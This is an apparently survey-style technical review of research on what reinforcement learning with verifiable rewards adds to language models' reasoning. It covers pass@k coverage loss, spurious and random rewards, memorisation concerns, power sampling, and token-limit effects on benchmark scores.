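Wu and colleagues argue that the limit arises because these algorithms can reward only answers that the model has produced, and many correct answers are too unlikely to turn up. They therefore count a problem as accessible only if the chance of solving it in one attempt is above some small threshold ε.

If that chance is one in a million and the model makes eight attempts each time it is given the problem, it will need to be given the problem about 125,000 times, on average, to find a correct answer. Until then, training can make the answer more likely only by teaching the model something useful on other problems. The argument does not rule out such transfer, so experiments are needed to measure how much occurs.

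In Wu's experiments, trained models solved some questions that the original models could not, but all eight failed more questions that the originals could solve. The difference was small for the 14-billion-parameter models. NVIDIA trained ProRL-1.5B-v2 for much longer than usual, and out of 3,404 questions it solved 48 that its original could not and failed 175 that its original could solve.

Two sets of puzzles show the difference between sharpening and loss. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the earlier ProRL model was right on 96% of single attempts and its starting model on 12%, but both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting legs, the ProRL model scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% and the ProRL model 30%.

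Some of the mathematics results are weaker evidence. With 8,192 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems and the ProRL model solved 83.3%. But random guessing would almost always find the right answer within that many attempts, so a model that gives more varied answers has an advantage even if it reasons no better.

### Less varied answers

Training also makes a model's answers less varied. Researchers measure variety with entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and grows as the model spreads its probability over more answers. In the study by Wu and colleagues, ProRL's average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. This is roughly equivalent to going from 3.7 equally common answers per question to 1.9.

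A fall in answer entropy is partly a sign of success, since a model that is always right has none. It does harm only when the answers that disappear include the correct one. Token-level entropy can be misleading here. In ProRL it rose from 0.44 to 0.52, so the model became less certain about its next token even as its final answers became more alike.

The sampling settings may exaggerate the loss of coverage. Yue and Wu both sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely. They also used a cut-off that excludes the least likely tokens, which together hold up to 5% of the probability. Suppose a trained model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%. The temperature setting changes these to 97.5% and 2.5%, and the cut-off then removes the second token, so the model can't produce a solution that starts with it, however many attempts it makes.

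Yue and colleagues tested part of this by raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced variety explains only some of the narrowing.

### Training too long on solved problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute much of the loss to which problems the updates come from. If a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt is p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by

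k · (1 − p)^(k − 1)

times that increase. At p = 1/8, pass@256 already differs from 100% by about one part in 10^15. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts therefore has almost nothing left to add to pass@256, but ordinary training keeps updating on it and can make the model worse at other problems.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes. By the end, problems the model solved on at least seven of eight attempts carried 64.3% of the weight in training, up from 16.0%. From the fifth pass to the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

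Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed on all 256 attempts. The model began solving some of them early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so the overall score did not show the gains. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

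GRPO would have provided no training signal on those problems, so Chen and colleagues gave every wrong answer a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group's average. This makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and leaves more probability for answers that have not been sampled.

Chen and colleagues built a full training method on this idea, which mostly ignores problems the model can already solve. The trained model matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on four benchmarks. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems. The method was somewhat less reliable than GRPO, which had the higher pass@1 on all four benchmarks. Making repeated wrong answers less likely also makes a model guess more widely, which by itself helps on AIME at 256 attempts. The study tested only mathematics, on one model, and the same experiment on code would be more convincing.

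### Which errors training removes

*Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) sorts a model's remaining single-attempt errors by what would fix them. The table shows the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after 150 steps of GRPO.

| Source of the error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, which a lower temperature removes | 12.7% | 4.3% |
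| Scattered answers, which a majority vote of 16 removes | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| The correct answer appears in 16 attempts but is not the most common | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| The correct answer never appears in 16 attempts | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| All errors | 61.2% | 48.6% |

All of the improvement came from fixing errors that can also be removed without knowing the right answer, by lowering the temperature or taking a vote. Training did not help where a wrong answer was the most common one. The rise from 15.6% to 16.8% represents only six problems and may be noise, but the lack of improvement is still informative. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports a similar view with evidence that training changes the model's output probabilities but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

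Fan argues that the cause is the goal of maximising pass@1, whatever the algorithm. Let q(a) be the share of attempts that end in answer a. Then

pass@1 = ½ · (Brier score) + ½ · (sum of q(a)² over all answers).

The probability that the model gives the correct answer, q(correct), is half the Brier score plus half the chance that two attempts agree. The Brier score is 2q(correct) minus that chance, and on average it is highest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. The chance of agreement grows whenever the model concentrates on one answer, right or wrong.

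As in the earlier calibration example, a model that can't tell problems with the answer A (70% of them) from problems with the answer B (30%) gets its highest pass@1 by always answering A. This lowers its coverage, because it never solves a B problem, however many attempts it gets. If it instead answered A on 70% of attempts and B on the rest, 16 attempts at a B problem would include the right answer 99.7% of the time. A model that always answers A also stops producing the correct B answers it would need to learn the difference later.

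Fan proposes training mostly on the Brier score and returning to pass@1 near the end, but has tested this only in simulations. Fan says this approach would not help with problems whose correct answer never appears. Those problems need outside information, such as a teacher's solutions.

### Counting only correct reasoning

Wen and colleagues object that pass@k gives base models credit for correct answers reached by bad reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K (short for chain of thought), counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If D of G sampled attempts meet this standard, the score for a problem is the chance that K attempts drawn from the G include at least one of the D.

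The researchers applied the stricter count to DAPO-Qwen-32B, which Yue and colleagues had also tested, and to its base model. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each chain of reasoning several times, and the researchers checked some of the verdicts by hand. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter count at every k up to 1,024, on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data cutoff.

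However, the difference was small on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's physics questions and free-form answers were too unlike the training problems, which all had whole-number answers.

They also prove that rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning, provided that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose 20% of attempts use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, while unsound reasoning gives it 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26. With GRPO's formula and a large group, sound attempts get an average advantage of about +1.46 and unsound ones about −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning even though no one checks the reasoning itself. But the proof covers only the training problems, and it is compatible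 with sharpening, since the model already produced the sound reasoning that training makes more common.

The experiment's main weakness is its judge, a small reasoning model that may favor full, tidy solutions like its own and reject sound but terse ones from a base model. Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand for AIME problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. They found at least one valid solution from the base model for five of the six problems they could judge, and from the trained version for four of six. These samples are tiny and come from a smaller model, so they don't refute Wen and colleagues, but they suggest that correct answers reached through invalid reasoning inflate trained models' scores too.

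Together, the AIME results are fair evidence that this trained model reasons correctly on problems where its base model mostly guesses. They don't show that the base model could never produce the same reasoning, because it might do so if given more than 1,024 attempts.

### When coverage matters

Most people ask a model once and need that answer to work. In the example with two problems, training made the model fifteen times as likely to be right on a single attempt, and few users would give that up for a better result after 256 tries. A higher pass@256 is also useful only if someone can recognise the one correct answer among the 256.

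Programmers can sometimes pick out a correct program from many attempts because they can run tests. OpenAI's o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs per subtask and chose among them, and a system like that loses points if training has removed the only approach that works. The range of problems a model can solve given many attempts also affects later training, because the model learns little or nothing from rewards on problems it never solves.

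The runs behind these results were small. Yue and colleagues used 2,000 problems with eight attempts each for their own training, and none of the models they tested had more than 32 billion parameters. Raising the number of training attempts per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@128, but it stayed below the base model's. Yue and colleagues limited their claim to "the current state of RLVR" and suggested that larger runs, better exploration, and tasks in which a model acts over many turns might give a different result. Some later teams, using longer runs or harder tasks, report that their trained models solved problems the starting model never solved.

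## Random and wrong rewards that still raised scores

Researchers can test what a reward contributes by replacing it with a useless one and training again. In 2025, researchers trained a popular mathematics model by rewarding answers at random, and its score on a standard test rose by 21 points. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29 points. Most models from other families gained little or nothing from useless rewards, so the mathematics model must have already learned something useful before this training. Researchers disagree about whether it had learned a good way of reasoning or memorized the test problems.

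### Rewards from correct to random

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps. They ran the training several times, changing only the rule for giving a reward of 1. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| An attempt earned the reward if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| its answer was correct | 29.1 points |
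| its answer matched the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| its answer matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| a coin toss came up heads | 21.4 points |
| it put anything at all in the answer box | 13.8 points |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers kept only training problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. This reward still carried some information. Many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so rewarding them may have reinforced reasoning that was mostly sound. The model also had to state a readable answer to earn any reward.

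Scores rose even though a coin toss carries no information about the answer. They also rose by 15 to 20 points when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%, though some runs took longer to reach those gains. At 0% nothing changed, because when all rewards are identical, every advantage is zero.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also improved when the researchers rewarded wrong answers. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, gained substantially only from correct rewards. Most Llama models' scores stayed the same or fell with the useless rewards.

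### A habit of writing Python

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It could not run the code, so it wrote the output itself, often accurately. It got 60.9% of the answers with code right, compared with 28.0% of those without. Training with the useless rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more, and to 95.6% with the coin-toss reward.

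If each kind of answer had kept its accuracy, a rise from 65% to 95.6% would have lifted the overall score from 49.4% to about 59.5%. That increase is roughly half the gain from the coin-toss reward, so the model must also have improved in other ways, for instance by repeating itself less.

Shao and colleagues then encouraged the model to write code by making it begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15 points without training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points and that of Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92% of its answers but was more accurate when it didn't. Nearly all of its gain from reinforcement learning came from problems on which it stopped writing code.

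They also tried to suppress the Python habit by withholding the reward from any answer that contained the word "python". The answer-box reward then no longer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores. The wrong-answer reward still worked as well as before on MATH-500 but less well on harder tests, and correct rewards still produced gains. The Python habit therefore explains part of the effect, and how much it explains depends on the reward.

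### How a coin toss can change a model

GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so random rewards should, on average, raise a token's probability as much as they lower it. Shao and colleagues attribute the imbalance to clipping, the rule that stops an update from moving a token's probability too far. Clipping matters here because they updated the model eight times for each batch of attempts.

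ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the batch. With their setting, the update ignores attempts with a positive advantage once ρ passes 1.2, and attempts with a negative advantage once it falls below 0.8. The remaining attempts push the token's probability down when ρ is above 1.2 and up when it is below 0.8, so clipping pulls the probability back towards its old value.

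Clipping affects common and rare tokens differently. A token that started at 85% probability would have to reach 102% before clipping pulled it down, which is impossible, but clipping pulls it up if it drops below 68%. For a token that started at 2%, the downward pull begins at 2.4%. Over many updates, the model does more of what it already did often. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that included writing Python, which was correlated with correct answers. A model whose frequent behaviors don't help it answer correctly gains nothing from this.

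When the researchers used three different methods to remove clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved scores. Some runs without clipping still improved a lot, apparently by chance, so clipping can't be the only way random rewards raise scores. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) agrees that clipping makes a model's output less varied under random rewards, but reports that less variety is not enough to raise scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes another explanation, based on the strength of the starting model. On that view, the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything, and random rewards can also help strong models outside the Qwen family.

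The effect of random rewards also depends on the prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. The model responded differently to the training when an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the random tokens.

### Whether Qwen had seen the test

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the useless rewards mainly helped Qwen recall test problems from its pretraining data. (This is a different Wu from the author of *The Invisible Leash*.) They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, after the Qwen model came out,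 Qwen completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly.

It is hard to explain those figures unless Qwen had seen much of MATH-500. To test whether this also explains the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, such as long expressions of fractions and squares. Because the answers had many decimal places, they gave partial credit for coming close:

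r = 1 − ½ · min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

where a is the model's answer and b the correct one. (They add a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero.) An answer of 99.5 when the correct one is 100 would earn about 0.75. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and ended above the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding answers for being wrong quickly ruined the model's performance.

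The arithmetic experiment is good evidence that random rewards don't teach new mathematics, but weaker evidence that memory caused the gains on MATH-500, because the new problems were also of a different kind. Writing Python without running it may help little with long decimals, so Shao's explanation could also account for the failure.

New competition problems make a fairer comparison. On AIME 2024, coin-toss rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, written after the model's training data ended, correct rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Qwen could complete a fifth of the 2024 problems word for word from the first 60% of their text, but none of the 2025 problems. This fits the memory explanation, although each competition has only 30 problems. However, Shao and colleagues report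 that the model stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed, which it could not do by recalling answers alone.

Both explanations can be partly right. Wu and colleagues themselves use clipping to explain how training led models to give memorised answers. *Checking the Checkers* calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

### Training on a single problem

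Correct rewards can also produce large gains from very little training data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang and others (2025) used reinforcement learning on one mathematics problem. When Shao and colleagues repeated this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its MATH-500 score rose by 26.0 points, compared with 29.1 points using GRPO on the full training set. One problem can't contain the mathematics needed for 500 others, so the model must have learned most of what it used on the test elsewhere.

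The method often failed on models outside the Qwen family. Its results also varied with the details of the implementation. Shao's version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8%, while the model released by Wang's team scored 71.2%. Wang's team had added a term to the objective that keeps the output varied. Shao's comparison covered only mathematics, so it doesn't show whether one programming exercise would improve coding as much.

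### Sampling more carefully from the starting model

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raised scores without any training. They reasoned that if reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, it should be possible to sharpen the model's output directly. Their method, power sampling, aims to pick whole answers in proportion to p⁴, where p is the probability that the starting model gives the answer.

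This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model begins 40% of its programs with line A and always finishes them the same way. The other 60% begin with line B and split evenly among three programs, at 20% each. If we sharpen only the first line by raising its probabilities to the fourth power, the weights are 0.4⁴ for A and 0.6⁴ for B, so the model picks A 16% of the time. If we sharpen whole programs the same way, the weights are 0.4⁴ for A and 3 × 0.2⁴ for B, so it picks A 84% of the time.

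Computing p⁴ for every possible answer is infeasible, so the software starts with a draft, rewrites it from a random point onwards, and compares the two versions' probabilities to decide whether to keep the new one. It repeats this as the answer grows. No step checks whether the answer is right. Karan and Du estimate that the method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

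| Starting model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
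| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

GRPO stayed ahead on mathematics for both Qwen models. Power sampling scored higher on HumanEval, a set of short Python functions, but the GRPO models had trained only on mathematics, so this result is little evidence about reinforcement learning on code. Most of the improvement also came from lowering the temperature, which takes no extra computation. Comparing a trained model with its starting model at ordinary temperature therefore overstates what training adds, because lowering the starting model's temperature could produce some of the same gains.

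Power sampling did not help on harder problems in a later test. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, a small Qwen3 base model scored 10.0% with either power sampling or ordinary sampling, and 11.1% when it always chose the most likely token. Across the AIME tests, power sampling nearly doubled the share of responses that never reached an answer, from 12.2% to 22.4%. Power sampling is also slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy, including on HumanEval.

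### Random changes to the parameters

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) replaced reinforcement learning with random search. They made 5,000 copies of a model, added small random numbers to each copy's parameters, and scored the copies on 200 training problems. They kept the best 50 and chose each test answer by a vote among them. Unlike the coin-toss experiment, this method uses correct answers, but only to choose among copies. All the methods compared had the same training compute.

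The voting copies beat GRPO for all six tested models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and for three of the six on MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks.

| Starting model | MBPP before | GRPO, one answer | Random changes, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B Instruct | 30.9% | 42.8% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct | 62.3% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B Instruct | 69.5% | 77.0% | 75.9% |
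| OLMo3-7B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.8% | 75.1% |
| OLMo3-7B base | 29.1% | 58.5% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 56.4% | 61.0% | 65.2% |

The only base model in the comparison gained 29 points on MBPP from GRPO and 11 from random changes. The other models had already gone through post-training, which left less for either method to improve.

Comparing 50 votes with a single answer is unfair, and voting also helped the GRPO models. But when Gan and Isola distilled the 50 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model into one, it still scored 74.9% on GSM8K, compared with 72.1% for GRPO. Much of the improvement came from formatting answers correctly. For the 3-billion-parameter model, 19.0 points of the GSM8K score came from problems that the starting model had solved correctly but whose answers it had presented wrongly, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

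Gan and Isola conclude that many slightly altered versions of a large pretrained model are each better than the original at some task. In the largest model they examined, with 32 billion parameters, 64% of random parameter changes left the GSM8K score the same or higher. They suggest that this could partly explain why random rewards work, since even an update in an arbitrary direction has a fair chance of helping. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. Adding a random bias to the model's output scores, without changing its parameters, worked as well or better on most reasoning tasks. The benefit may therefore come from generating varied answers, selecting among them and voting, rather than from slightly different models that are better at the task.

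### What a study has to rule out

A higher score after reinforcement learning does not by itself show that the model learned the task from the reward. Models may still learn from correct rewards, since OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, as did Qwen on the newly generated arithmetic.

The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a run with useless rewards as a control. In the original experiment, the score rose 29.1 points with correct rewards, but only 7.7 of those points are clearly due to the rewards being correct, because the control run gained the rest. The test problems should also be newer than the model or freshly generated, which matters for software benchmarks too.

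Researchers should measure the starting score as carefully as the final one. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowered the base models' scores, and that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only brought it back to its performance without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results for the same models, and found discrepancies. They argue that a trained model should at least beat its starting model when the starting model is given a few worked examples in the prompt. Karan and Du's results suggest that the two models should also be compared at low temperature, and Gan and Isola's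 suggest that both should get the same number of votes.

These controls are practical for small studies. Each of Shao's runs took about a day on eight GPUs, so a random-reward control would add about another day. For a company whose main run occupies thousands of GPUs for weeks, a full-length control would take far more compute, and a shorter one would not show what the useless reward might do later in training.

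## Twenty trained models under a token limit

Every benchmark run limits how many tokens a model may write, and an answer that hits the limit before stating a result usually scores zero. A model can therefore raise its score by learning to answer in time, even if its reasoning doesn't improve. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) measured this effect by comparing 20 released models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the models they were trained from. The study covers physics and mathematics problems, not code.

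At tight token limits, most of the change in scores came from finishing answers within the limit. With enough tokens, the trained models were mostly more reliable. They rarely solved problems their starting models had finished but always got wrong, though this result depends partly on Yang's definitions.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

Each model wrote eight answers per problem, at limits from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. These included the model's training limit, the longest answer its developers allowed during reinforcement learning. Yang splits the change in pass@1 at a given limit into three parts:

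- Finishing is the part that comes from answering before the limit.
- Reliability is the part that comes from being right more often once finished.
- Reach is what the trained model scores on problems where the starting model finished all eight answers and got every one wrong, minus what the starting model scores in the reverse case.

The parts add up exactly:

change in pass@1 = finishing + reliability + reach.

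Suppose a test has 100 problems. On 20 of them, the starting model finishes all eight answers but gets every one wrong. On the other 80, it finishes 50% of its answers, and 60% of the finished answers are right. After training, it finishes 75% of its answers on those 80 problems, and 80% of the finished answers are right. Finishing more answers adds (0.75 − 0.50) × 0.80 × 80 = 16 points, and greater reliability adds 0.50 × (0.80 − 0.60) × 80 = 8 points.

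The trained model also gets 10% of its attempts right on the 20 unsolved problems, which adds 2 points. Suppose the starting model scores 1 point on problems that the trained model finished eight times and always got wrong. Reach is then 2 − 1 = 1. Yang adds the subtracted point to reliability, raising it from 8 to 9, to keep the total exact. The total is then 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 points, matching the score's rise from 24% to 50%.

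The subtraction allows for luck, because in only eight attempts each model will miss some problems that it can sometimes solve.

### Scores at tight limits

At 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the starting models finished only 12% to 65% of their physics answers and 56% to 90% of their MATH-500 answers. Changes in how often models finished accounted for 82% of the change in scores at these limits (71% on physics and 92% on MATH-500). That share includes losses as well as gains. Some models had trained with long limits and learned to write longer answers, so at tight limits they finished less often and scored lower than before training.

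ProRL v2, an NVIDIA model trained with an 8,000-token limit, shows the opposite effect. At that limit, the starting model finished 45% of its physics answers and the trained model finished 99%. The score rose by 17.8 points, with 20.3 points gained from finishing more answers and 2.6 lost to lower reliability. Reliability appeared to fall because the newly finished problems were harder. On problems that both models usually finished, it rose by 2.3 points.

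The starting models could often catch up with more tokens. Yang picked problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher at a limit of 4,000 tokens, then scored both sets of models on separate answers. The trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. On problems picked the same way at 8,000 tokens, the trained models scored 65%, and the starting models rose from 38% to 59% with more tokens.

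A higher token limit does not always help. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that when responses from models based on a small distilled version of R1 exceeded 32,000 tokens, they usually exceeded 64,000 too.

Reinforcement learning can also improve scores while making answers shorter, although Ord emphasizes longer outputs. In *GlyphBench* (2026), training cut the share of answers that hit a 32,000-token limit from 22.6% to 6.5%. Average length fell from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700, and accuracy rose. Training on mathematics or code also reduced the number of cut-off answers. Finishing an answer probably matters in programming too, since a program that stops halfway will usually fail its tests, but Yang's percentages can't be applied to code.

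A comparison at one fixed limit can therefore favour either model. Three of the 20 trained models scored below their starting models on physics at 16,000 tokens but not at their own, longer training limits. Yang recommends comparing models at or above the training limit and reporting how often each model finishes its answers.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, had already found that mathematics scores depended heavily on the output limit. They retested several models trained from the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, and averaged the scores over repeated runs. Only one model, DeepScaleR, improved significantly across benchmarks. Some of the tests had only 30 or 40 problems, so the researchers could easily have missed gains of a few points. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025),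 in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that several reported gains shrank or disappeared when they matched the sampling budgets, prompts and dataset versions.

### Reliability when there is room to finish

The table shows five of Yang's models on physics at their training limits. Changes are in percentage points, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

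| Trained model | Token limit | Answers finished, before and after | Finishing | Reliability | Reach | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 | 8,000 | 45%, 99% | +20.3 | −2.6 | 0.0 | +17.8 |
| DeepScaleR | 24,000 | 94%, 98% | +2.0 | +2.7 | +0.4 | +5.1 |
| QuestA | 24,000 | 98%, 81% | −3.6 | +5.1 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 24,000 | 98%, 97% | −0.9 | +4.7 | +1.3 | +5.2 |
| Polaris-1.7B | 48,000 | 99%, 90% | −2.7 | +2.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

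For 16 of the 20 trained models, the starting model already finished at least 93% of its physics answers within the token limit used in training. Reliability rose in all 16, by an average of 3.2 points, while finishing added 0.2 points. Reliability also rose in all 16 on problems that the starting and trained models both nearly always finished, and this rise was statistically clear in 12.

Yang then tested whether the more reliable models were using steps their starting models lacked. Yang drew 40 problems that a starting model had solved on one to four of eight attempts and on which the trained model did better. A language model compared a right answer from the trained model with a wrong answer from the starting model, without being told which was which, and named the step that made the difference. A second language model looked for that step in the starting model's other answers.

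In 12 cases, the two answers differed only in form or grading, and in two the named step turned out not to matter. In each of the remaining 26 cases, the starting model had written the step in at least one of its answers. In 17 of those, its wrong answers stated the step but did not carry it through. This supports the view that training helped the model use knowledge it already had more reliably, although no person checked these readings.

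The 12 cases that differed only in form or grading also suggest that some of the reliability gain came from writing answers the checker would accept. The checker could reject a correct answer for its units or format. But when a language model regraded the physics answers, the gain fell by only about 8%.

### Problems only the trained model solved

Reach added at most 2.1 points for any model on any of the four test sets. On the main physics set with a 16,000-token limit, the trained model solved a problem that the other model failed to solve in eight finished attempts in 128 cases. The reverse happened in 153 cases.

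Yang checked 144 of the trained models' exclusive wins on physics, and five (3.5%) held up. For 121 of the wins, the starting models made 56 more attempts per problem and solved 87. Another 22 stopped being exclusive when both models wrote new answers, and nine differed only in the form of the answer, which left three. Yang read the other 23 without making more attempts, and two held up.

The trained models could still have gained overall despite that low figure, because many of the starting models' exclusive wins would also disappear with more attempts. On a harder set of 671 physics problems, Yang gave both sides 24 more attempts on the problems that only the other model had solved. The trained models kept 162 of their wins, solving them again in new attempts while the starting models still failed, and the starting models kept 70 of theirs. The difference is about five problems per pair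 of models, so the trained models could solve a slightly wider range of problems.

### How the definitions affect the result

Eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, and the studies of coverage used hundreds or thousands of attempts. Using only eight doesn't necessarily make reach too small, because it also counts some lucky successes. But subtracting the reverse cases can hide real changes. If training taught a model to solve five problems and made it forget how to solve five similar ones, reach would be about zero.

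Reach also gives only partial credit for a newly solved problem. If the trained model solves the problem on one attempt in eight, reach rises by an eighth of a problem, but coverage would count it in full. A reach of 2.1 points can therefore come from many more than 2.1% of the test problems.

Yang's requirement that the starting model finish all eight answers matters most for ProRL v2. When a starting model left some answers unfinished and got none right, Yang counted the trained model's success as a gain in finishing or reliability rather than reach. In the 16 pairs checked, such problems made up about a third of the gain where the starting model often hit the training limit, and about a tenth elsewhere. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved only 43 of the 156 such problems that the trained models got right. Counting these problems as unsolved by the starting model would raise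 ProRL v2's reach from almost zero to 6.7 points, while no other model's would exceed 1.9.

Yang calls these gains changed behaviour because, in 56 of the 57 cases where a step decided the outcome, that step appeared in the starting model's own answers. This is a reasonable test of whether training added knowledge, but a less convincing test of whether it added ability. A model that can write every step but never combines them into a correct answer can't do the task, and training that fixes this has added something useful.

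Reinforcement learning also had less to add because all 20 starting models already wrote long chains of reasoning, and distillation had widened the range of problems they could solve. The results therefore don't show what reinforcement learning adds to a model that has only been pretrained.

The main physics set has a similar limitation. Its 300 problems were limited to those that an 8-billion-parameter model from another part of the study could solve at least sometimes, which excluded many of the hardest. On the harder set of 671 problems, which had no such filter, reach ranged from −0.6 to +1.8 points. Most of the models had also trained on almost no physics, so they had little chance to learn new physics from the reward. The set of 276 recent competition mathematics problems is a fairer test of what training taught. On that set, reach ranged from −0.2 to +2.1 points and was clearly above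 zero for nine of the 20 models.

### Training an 8-billion-parameter model on physics

The released models differ in their data, algorithms and length of training, so Yang also ran a controlled experiment, training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model on physics for 60 updates with a limit of about 12,000 tokens. On 87 hard problems kept out of training, the score rose from 16% to 26%. The model finished 69% of its answers, up from 39%, but the share of finished answers that were correct stayed at 38%. It also used words such as "wait" and "actually" half as often per answer.

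In another run with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the model learned less about finishing and became slightly more reliable. This is only one run, so it is tentative evidence that the training limit affects what a model learns.

Yang then tried to teach the model to set up the physics of a problem by identifying the principles and quantities involved. The methods included hints in the prompt, a stronger model's solutions, and rewards for writing a good setup. Hints raised the score on held-out problems by about 1 point over ordinary reinforcement learning, which could be chance, and the stronger model's solutions lowered it by 5 points. None of the methods that Yang could evaluate showed a clear benefit.

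Repeated training on 60 hard problems raised the model's success rate on them from 10% to 28%, but did not improve results on 293 other hard training problems or on the held-out set. But these runs were short, and ProRL v2 trained for about fifty times as many steps.

### Different runs improve the same problems

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a starting model can already do, separate runs from the same model should improve performance on similar problems. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, tested this with 18 post-training runs, most of them reinforcement learning, from two 1.5-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-Math and a distilled version of R1. The study focused on mathematics problems that a starting model solved at least once but in less than about 10% of attempts.

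Duan split the runs from each starting model into two groups and compared their average gains on each problem. If the groups' gains have a correlation of r, the average over all the runs has a reliability of

R = 2r / (1 + r).

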